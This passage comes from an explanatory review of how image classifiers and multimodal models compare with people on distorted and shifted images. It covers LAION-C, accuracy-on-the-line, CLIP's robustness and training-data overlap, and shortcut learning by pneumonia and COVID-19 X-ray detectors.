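For years, researchers measured robustness by adding noise, blur or fog to ImageNet photographs, assuming that classifiers had not been trained on such images. But the billions of web pictures used to train some models include all three distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are unlikely to occur online. They named the test after LAION, a large collection of web pictures used for training.

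The six distortions each come in five strengths. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, another shifts strips of it sideways, and a third redraws it in short vertical lines. The other three cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other pictures, or brighten and darken alternate squares. Nineteen students each sorted 600 distorted pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, after seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. They earned a bonus for good results. Their warm-up used different distortions, so they had no more practice on these six than the models had.

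| Accuracy | All six | Mosaic | Shifted strips | Vertical lines | Shapes | Patches | Brightness squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
| EVA-02 | 66.8% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% |
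| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |

The best model beat the best human score by 12 points overall. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, because only a few years earlier people were much better than any model at recognising distorted pictures. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, scored far below all the others.

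The models' lead comes entirely from the three distortions on the right. On the first three, EVA-02 averaged 63.3% and the best people 64.0%. The shapes and patches hide between about 60% and 93% of the object, depending on the distortion's strength, and Li and colleagues think some models do well by recognising the remaining background. If so, the models are better at guessing what the picture contained, which is useful but different from recognising a hidden object.

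The "best person" in the top row is also a combination of several people's best results, because each student saw only two of the six distortions. Each student saw about 300 pictures per distortion, so each of these results has a margin of error of five or six points. That could explain the differences on the first three distortions, but the overall lead of 12 points is too large.

### Results from 2026

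Newer models have extended the lead on some tests and remain far behind on others. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the black silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues had shown to ten people. The people averaged 71.9% accuracy, and 34 models scored higher, including GPT-5.5 (76.2%), Claude Opus 4.8 (78.7%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (82.3%). Because the test used only 80 images, GPT-5.5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 85%. The people also saw each silhouette for only a fraction of a second, and the models had no such limit.

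*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* found that multimodal language models in 2026 described complex scenes about as well as people did, even on a private set of pictures that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

Tests that change the viewpoint give conflicting results. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared models with more than 300 people at picking the odd one out among objects shown from different angles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, people scored 78.9 and VGGT, a model trained on several views of each scene, scored 83.0. DINOv2, trained on single images, scored 28.5. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the training on several views probably explains the difference.

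Multimodal language models did much worse on a related task in *4MT-VLM* (2026), which tests whether the viewer can recognise a scene after the viewpoint has moved around it. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100% when the viewpoint stayed the same and 35% when it moved by 45 degrees, while the human score fell only from 100% to 90%. Each percentage comes from about 20 trials, and the human scores seem to come from a single set of answers, so only the large differences are informative.

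The gap was also large in *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether a viewer can combine local details into a whole figure. On 60 identical items, with the same questions and marking, two people averaged 66.7%, GPT-5.5 scored 18.3%, and the best of three models scored 30.0%. But in the full benchmark, the best model beat the human average on one family of tasks, by 88% to 71%. So an average over several kinds of visual task can favour people or models, depending on which kinds it includes.

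### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

Two observers with equal accuracy may fail on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. Researchers measure this with error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

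Two people who are each right on 72% of the silhouettes would by chance both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of them. If they do so on 79%, $\kappa$ is about 0.48, close to the average of 0.489 that Athreya and Malladi found between pairs of people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, 30 fell below this level. The other four were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Pro and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6, was more accurate but had a $\kappa$ of only 0.389, so a newer, more accurate model doesn't necessarily make more human-like mistakes.

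On LAION-C, $\kappa$ between people and models ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, similar to the range for older models on older tests. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found no model that agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. They reanalysed tests with 65 combinations of distortion and strength, and ranked the combinations by how much each lowered human accuracy. Models usually beat people when the distortion was mild. Under heavy blur, people often did better, and at the most extreme strengths people were only guessing. An average over all strengths combines these different results, so Xu and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched levels of human difficulty.

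### What a fair human baseline needs

A human baseline, the human score that researchers compare with a model's, depends on what training the people had, how much time they were given, how many people and images were included, and how the answers were marked. Each of these factors changed, or could have changed, the result of at least one comparison described above.

How much training human participants should have depends on the claim being tested. To show that a model beats people at a task, researchers need people who have learned the task, which took Shankar and colleagues months for ImageNet. Otherwise, a model tuned on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs may do better only because it has learned the list of classes more thoroughly. Testing whether a model copes better with unfamiliar images requires people who haven't practised on them, as with LAION-C.

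Viewing time matters just as much. On the rotated objects, human accuracy was 29 points higher with no time limit than at 40 milliseconds. Short exposures are reasonable for studying the first stage of human vision, but the resulting scores understate what people can do at work, where they can usually look again. If speed or cost matters in practice, researchers can report accuracy at several time limits.

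A study needs enough people as well as enough images. A thousand images were enough to measure the accuracy of each of Shankar and colleagues' participants to within about one or two percentage points, but accuracy varied by more than five points between participants. Testing one participant on more images would not have revealed that variation. It also helps to report both average and best human accuracy, as Li and colleagues did, because "better than people" could refer to either.

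People and machines should be tested on the same images, and those images should not be chosen based on either side's failures. Ollikka and colleagues partly corrected for this kind of selection by separately scoring the poses that had not fooled EfficientNet. Results should also be reported separately for kinds of image on which people and machines have different strengths. Shankar and colleagues recommend separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects, because in a single ImageNet score a model's knowledge of dog breeds can make up for its mistakes on cups and nails.

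People and models must be scored against the same answer key, and that key needs checking. A key written by people will contain their mistakes, and a model will lose points for correct answers where the key is wrong. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on difficult ImageNet images rose from 34% to 55% after annotators working with Kisel and colleagues rechecked their labels, although the model's answers had not changed. Some of that gain may come from annotators accepting a plausible suggestion too readily. Reviewers should therefore judge human and machine answers together, without knowing which is which, as Shankar and colleagues did.

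## Patterns across many models and the effect of larger training data

Researchers have tested dozens of classifiers on both ImageNet and shifted images, and the classifiers score lower on the shifted images. When the two sets of scores are plotted against each other, the points usually lie close to a line, so a classifier's ImageNet score predicts its score on the shifted images fairly well. Vision-language models such as CLIP were the first to score far above these lines. Researchers disagree about whether such models cope better with unfamiliar images or have simply trained on more kinds of image.

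### How harder images produce a line

Recht and colleagues used a simple model to show how a line could arise. They give each image a difficulty $t$ and each classifier a skill $s$, and assume that the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s-t)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. A classifier has a 50% chance of being right if its skill equals the image's difficulty, and an 84% chance if its skill is greater by 1.

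Suppose that the difficulties of the images in a test also follow a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A classifier is right when a standard draw $z$ is below $s-t$, which is the same as $z+t$ being below $s$. The sum $z+t$ follows a bell curve too, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. Accuracy on the whole test is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

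The table shows what happens when $\sigma$ is 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5.

| Skill | Accuracy, mean difficulty 0 | Accuracy, mean difficulty 0.5 | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 76% | 64% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 2.3 |

The better classifiers lose fewer percentage points of accuracy, although nothing in the model makes them especially robust. They are right by a wide margin on most images, so a small rise in difficulty changes few of their answers. But their error rates grow by a larger factor than those of weaker classifiers.

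The probit of an accuracy is the number that $\Phi$ turns into that accuracy, written $\Phi^{-1}$. The probit of 50% is 0, for example, and the probit of 84% is about 1. Taking probits turns the accuracy formula into a straight-line function of skill. If one test has mean $\mu_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$ and another has $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, eliminating $s$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_2)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_1)+\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

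Every classifier falls on this line, and the ranking stays the same. On the probit scale, the slope in the example is 1 and each classifier loses 0.35, but in percentage points the gap between skills 1 and 2 widens from 16 to 22. Harder images alone could therefore have given ImageNetV2 a slope above 1.

The probit scale fits the ImageNetV2 results well. On that scale, the accuracies of PNASNet, AlexNet and the best Fisher vector classifier fell by similar amounts (0.36, 0.31 and 0.32), although the Fisher vector classifiers did not fit the line through the raw percentages.

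Recht and colleagues stress that their model is not the true explanation. It assumes that a single scale of difficulty applies to every classifier, but that scale doesn't apply to people. In the experiment by Shankar and colleagues, FixRes lost 0.44 on the probit scale. The same loss would have taken Person A's accuracy from 91.9% to about 83%, but it fell only to 91.1%. The model also doesn't explain what makes an image difficult.

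### Accuracy above the line

Because better classifiers usually do better on shifted images too, a higher score on those images doesn't show that a method has made a classifier more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed subtracting the score one would expect. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a classifier with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

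$$\rho(f)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{accuracy}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

In the example above, the line predicts 64% accuracy on the harder test for a classifier with a standard accuracy of 76%. If the classifier scored 70% on the harder test, its effective robustness would be 6 percentage points.

A method can make a classifier less accurate and still leave it with high effective robustness. If about one in six answers from the classifier with scores of 92% and 86% were replaced with random labels, it would score about 76% and 71%, which is 7 points above the line. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes, which is −15 points in this example. A useful method should improve both measures.

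### Which methods helped

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions and fitted the line to 78 standard ones. Another 86 used methods meant to increase robustness, such as training on distorted pictures or on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network).

Almost none of these methods gave effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Among accurate classifiers, the main exceptions were some trained on far more data, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and 1.1 for Noisy Student, which used 300 million pictures collected by Google. It was −0.2 for another network trained on the same 300 million pictures.

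More data of the same kind did not improve robustness beyond what accuracy on the standard test predicted. Networks trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's training images were less accurate on both tests, but they stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies. Reducing the number of classes had the same result. If extra data helps robustness, it is probably because the new pictures are different, not just because there are more of them.

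Resistance to artificial distortions also poorly predicted how well networks would do on new photographs. Effective robustness to noise, blur and similar damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05.

Some methods helped with other natural shifts. One test used video and scored each classifier on its worst frame among nearly identical neighbours. Networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but their relative robustness was −8.5 because the training had made them much less accurate. Results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A combination of two methods for altering training pictures gave 11.2 points of effective robustness there, and the best model trained with extra data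 reached 29.1.

ImageNet-A shows that the choice of test images can make the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift nonlinear. It consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on them. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so later networks improved on it quickly without any special method.

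### Where the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models to test how general the pattern was. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in probit-scaled accuracy under shift that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Standard test | Shifted test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeat of CIFAR-10 with new pictures | 0.997 |
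| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |

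On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as modern networks. Longer training, different settings or more training images of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

The linear trend between accuracy on the original and shifted data broke down badly for microscope images of breast tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance on this two-class task) to 95% on images from the new one.

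Miller and colleagues also proved that a line must appear in a simple mathematical setting. Two classes of points form round clouds in a space with $d$ dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, then pushes each cloud in a random direction. If $d$ is large, a random direction is almost certain to run nearly parallel to any boundary chosen without knowledge of it, so the push hardly matters. What remains affects every classifier alike:

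$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{standard}})$$

The proof also suggests that the linear trend could fail under a shift that changes the shape of the data distribution. Ordinary random noise does this because it adds equal variation in every direction, while real images vary far more in some directions than in others. When the researchers added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10's images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The trend can also fail if a model has trained on data that contain information about the shift. Such a model can score above the trend line without being better at handling shifts absent from its training data.

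### Shifts where the line bends or reverses

The later paper *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that models with higher standard accuracy sometimes do worse on shifted data. This happened on the same tissue images and on four of five other commonly used datasets. On such data, the model with the best standard score could be one of the worst under the new conditions.

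In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved for simple linear classifiers that wrong training labels can reverse the line if the data also contain many irrelevant features. A model can fit a wrong label only by giving weight to features unrelated to the class. That weight may do little harm on the standard test, but it causes errors when the irrelevant features change. ImageNet has both wrong labels and irrelevant features such as backgrounds, yet its best-known shifts still follow a rising line, so having some of each must not be enough to cause a reversal.

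A small lead on ImageNet is a poor guide to which model will do better under distribution shift. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ResNet-50 networks that had learned their features without labels, each by a different method. DINO came first on ImageNet with 75.1% and MoCo came third with 74.4%, and they kept those places on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes, MoCo came first with 26.1% and DINO came eighth with 19.2%.

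### CLIP leaves the line

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, examines whether earlier classifiers' failures were due to neural networks in general or to training on ImageNet. Earlier studies could not separate these two possible causes because nearly all the classifiers they tested had been trained on ImageNet. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which is known as zero-shot classification.

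OpenAI tested CLIP on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, drawings and video frames. The best version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the shifted datasets as on ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy fell much less, and CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

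The team then used ImageNet's training images to fit a simple classifier to CLIP's features. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which the paper equates to about three years of progress by the best models. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy dropped 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and the only clear gain was on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet.

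This pattern makes sense if much of the 9.2 points came from learning ImageNet's labelling habits and typical scenes. It also complicates the claim that CLIP was more robust before the adaptation. Most of its effective robustness disappeared because its ImageNet score rose, while its accuracy on shifted images did not fall much. A model that has never trained on ImageNet scores lower there than it otherwise would, which lowers the score the line predicts for it elsewhere. The comparison with ResNet-101 is therefore partly between a strong model that had not trained on ImageNet and a weaker one that had.

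The choice of standard test doesn't fully explain the difference between CLIP and the ResNet-101, though. CLIP was far more accurate on most of the shifted sets, which matters to anyone who wants to classify such pictures.

### Separating language from data

CLIP had a much larger training set than ordinary classifiers, learned from captions, and was trained with a contrastive method, which teaches a model to give matching images and captions similar internal representations and mismatched ones different representations. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these possible explanations for CLIP's robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

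To test the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one network on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two networks were about equally robust to distribution shift, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the first network with the trained text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP made it more accurate, but no more robust than expected for its accuracy.

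They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset that does produce robust models, 15 million Flickr pictures with captions. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it class names using the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. CLIP trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had similar effective robustness.

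Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness. Changing the text prompts that describe each class raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, just as mixing in random answers would. Fang and colleagues concluded that effective robustness came almost entirely from the choice of training pictures. Captions matter indirectly, because they let researchers use varied pictures from the web without paying people to label them.

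Most of the networks in these experiments had ImageNet accuracies below 40%, so the results may not carry over fully to larger models. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same pattern in more accurate models. Zero-shot models trained on large web collections were robust, while those trained on ImageNet with captions were not. It also found that CLIP models kept a significant part of their robustness after further training on ImageNet, more than the original CLIP results had suggested.

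### Did the training data include the test?

A training set of hundreds of millions of web pictures may contain copies or near copies of the test images. OpenAI's team checked 35 datasets for overlap with CLIP's training data and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet could not overlap because its photographs were newer than the training data.

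Close matches in the training data matter more than exact copies. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP models trained on LAION, a dataset of captioned web pictures. A model correctly classified 69% of the test drawings that had near-copies in LAION and 35% of those with no close match.

The researchers then retrained the model without the close matches. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million of the 201 million pictures, and accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. On the line for ImageNet classifiers, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. The closest matches therefore accounted for 5 points, and an advantage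 of about 30 points remained.

But removing the drawings most like those in the test still leaves millions of other drawings in the training data. A model could learn what drawings look like from sketches of cats and cars, learn what dogs look like from photographs, and combine the two to recognise a sketch of a dog.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to remove all drawings and other renditions from LAION. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of LAION's pictures, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. The dataset from the 2023 experiment still contained at least 12 million renditions after pruning for all six of its test sets.

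Researchers trained CLIP on 57 million natural pictures, and it did much worse on renditions than CLIP models normally do. They concluded that web-scale training creates only the "illusion" of generalising to new styles. The program that selected the natural pictures was about 98% precise, so roughly a million pictures that weren't natural may have remained. Without them, the score on renditions might have been even lower.

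Together, the two experiments largely explain CLIP's success on drawings. It depends heavily on CLIP having trained on drawings, but those drawings need not include copies of the test images.

This explanation works less well for photographs. ImageNet's training set and LAION were about equally similar to the images in ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, and removing close matches to those images barely changed accuracy on them. CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet probably comes from something broader, such as more varied rooms, angles and cameras, but none of these experiments isolated the cause. The role of language isn't completely settled either. The 2024 paper accepts later evidence that rich captions contribute somewhat to robustness.

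### Standard shifted tests in 2026

CLIP models still lose accuracy on the standard shifted sets. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested a mid-sized CLIP model from 2021 with more than 20 methods that adjust it to unlabelled test images as they arrive. The table shows the model alone, with TPS, which had the highest average on the four natural shifts, and with BATCLIP, which did best on artificial corruptions.

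| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 66.7% | 60.9% | 46.1% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 25.5% |
| With TPS | 70.3% | 64.0% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 27.4% |
| With BATCLIP | 66.9% | 60.9% | 44.3% | 48.6% | 76.0% | 30.9% |

Huang and colleagues report an average drop of 9.5 points for CLIP alone across the four natural shifts. That average understates the problem because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes it easier. On the two sets with all 1,000 classes, CLIP lost 5.9 points on ImageNetV2 and 20.6 on drawings. It lost 41 points on corrupted pictures. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was mostly limited to natural shifts.

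These figures are for a five-year-old model. Newer models score much higher on ObjectNet and LAION-C, but multimodal language models' scores depend too much on the answer format to compare directly with CLIP's gaps.

Most classifiers still fail under conditions that are easy to create. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 classifiers, including vision-language models, on ImageNet pictures that had been printed or shown on a screen and then photographed again. Under the worst camera and lighting settings, average accuracy was below 20%.

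Artificial distortions may help to find the pictures a classifier will get wrong, even if Taori and colleagues' correlations suggest that they are a poor way to choose between classifiers. Wei and colleagues distorted each original picture and ranked the pictures by how uncertain a classifier became about the right answer. Under mild screen conditions, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained 67% of the later failures, compared with 58% when they ranked pictures by the classifier's confidence in the undistorted original.

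Several shifts can also occur together, as when a camera trap in a new place photographs a rare animal. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. Vision-language models and multimodal language models, including GPT-4o, did well on simple datasets even under shift, but much worse on complex real-world ones.

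### When the training data cover much of the web

Whether a test is a distribution shift depends on the model's training data. Drawings are rare in ImageNet, so a test of drawings is a large shift for a classifier trained on that dataset. The same test is closer to an ordinary held-out test for a model trained on 16 million renditions.

This matters when people treat a high score on drawings as evidence that the model will also cope with another kind of image that is missing from its training data. For many purposes it doesn't matter. For example, searching a museum's collection of drawings requires a model that recognises drawings, and training on drawings is a good way to get one.

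CLIP reads digitally rendered text well but scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, lower than a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images resembling those digits. "Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, describes the hope that varied enough training data will include images similar to those in every test as "a naive assumption".

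Handwritten digits are common, yet a training set of 400 million pictures left them out. A much larger collection would probably include them, but it would still lack pictures that people rarely post online, such as images from a new medical scanner or a factory's inspection camera. To test for a real shift, researchers therefore need to know what a model trained on, which companies often keep secret, or to use photographs taken after its training data were collected. New photographs ensure that the model has not trained on copies of the test images, but it may still have trained on millions of similar ones.

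## Image classifiers in hospitals and other workplaces

Hospitals, farms and wildlife surveys usually retrain a classifier on their own kind of image before they use it. It may still misidentify images under distribution shift, because it learned a shortcut or because the new images come from equipment or patients unlike those in its training data. A system can also cause problems without misidentifying anything, for example by leaving blurred photographs ungraded or fitting badly into the staff's work.

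### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The 158,323 X-rays came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet.

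Accuracy would be misleading here because only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays showed pneumonia, so a program that always predicted "no" would be almost 99% accurate. The researchers instead used AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Trained on | New X-rays from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
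|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

Scores were lower at the unfamiliar hospitals in all five comparisons, and in three the difference was too large to be chance. The other two differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

The biggest drop, from 0.931 to 0.815, is weak evidence that the network handled Indiana's X-rays worse. The network trained on both sources scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34%) than at NIH, so recognising the hospital helped it predict pneumonia.

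Consider a program that knows only the hospital and rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than every NIH one. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of the other X-rays that come from NIH. Two X-rays from the same hospital are tied, and a tie counts as half right, so

$$\text{AUC}=ab+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\big]=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

In the mixed test, $a$ was about 92% and $b$ about 80%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this without using the images and got 0.861.

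The networks could easily have learned to do the same. One that the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards without error. The emergency department and the wards had scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 33% and 41%, so this kind of shortcut can exist within one hospital.

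To test whether networks used this information, the researchers built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of the training X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on a mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixture and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is good evidence that the network used a shortcut, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

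Some of the drop between NIH and Mount Sinai may come from differences in labeling. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other sources used stricter criteria.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of an X-ray

In 2020 several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them elsewhere. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study the next year (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

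Like the earlier teams, DeGrave and colleagues took their positive and negative X-rays from separate collections. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific papers and websites, and the roughly 112,000 negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between two such collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first set, even though the Spanish positive and negative X-rays came from the same region.

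The researchers ruled out two other explanations. The performance of simpler networks fell as much, so the size of the network did not explain the gap. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Heat maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture, the patient's shoulders and the markers for left and right. The team therefore swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had a smaller effect. The test used only one pair of X-rays, so it shows that a marker can determine the prediction but not how often this happens.

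Testing a network at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that even at new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. If men are more likely to be infected at both hospitals, a network that uses sex as a clue will do fairly well at both.

Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative X-rays in four COVID-19 collections. Both differed in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but neither differed in the three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

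In both X-ray studies, researchers built the networks themselves and ran them on stored images, so the results show what could go wrong in a hospital but don't measure what happened to patients.

### New hospitals, cameras and regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from practical tasks in which the test data come from new places, times or users. The table covers five that use images. The scores are percentages except in the first row, where the score reflects both missed animals and false identifications and weights rare and common species equally.

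| Task | What changes | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Both scores on images from the new conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | no |
| Tumours in tissue samples | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | no |
| Treatments given to cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 | yes |
| Ears of wheat in a field | Country | 63.3 | 49.6 | yes |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Year | 48.6 | 32.3 | yes |

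The last column matters because the new images might simply be harder. In the bottom three rows, Koh and colleagues tested both networks on images from the new conditions, but only one had also trained on some images from those conditions. Harder images therefore can't explain the gaps in these rows, which show that local training data can improve results by 10 to 16 points.

In the hospital task, a network classifies small patches of lymph node by whether they contain tumour tissue. Half the patches do, so guessing would score 50%. Hospitals dye their samples differently, and Koh and colleagues cite evidence that this is the main source of variation in similar data. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), the scanners also differ, with three of the five hospitals sharing one type and the other two each using a different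 one.

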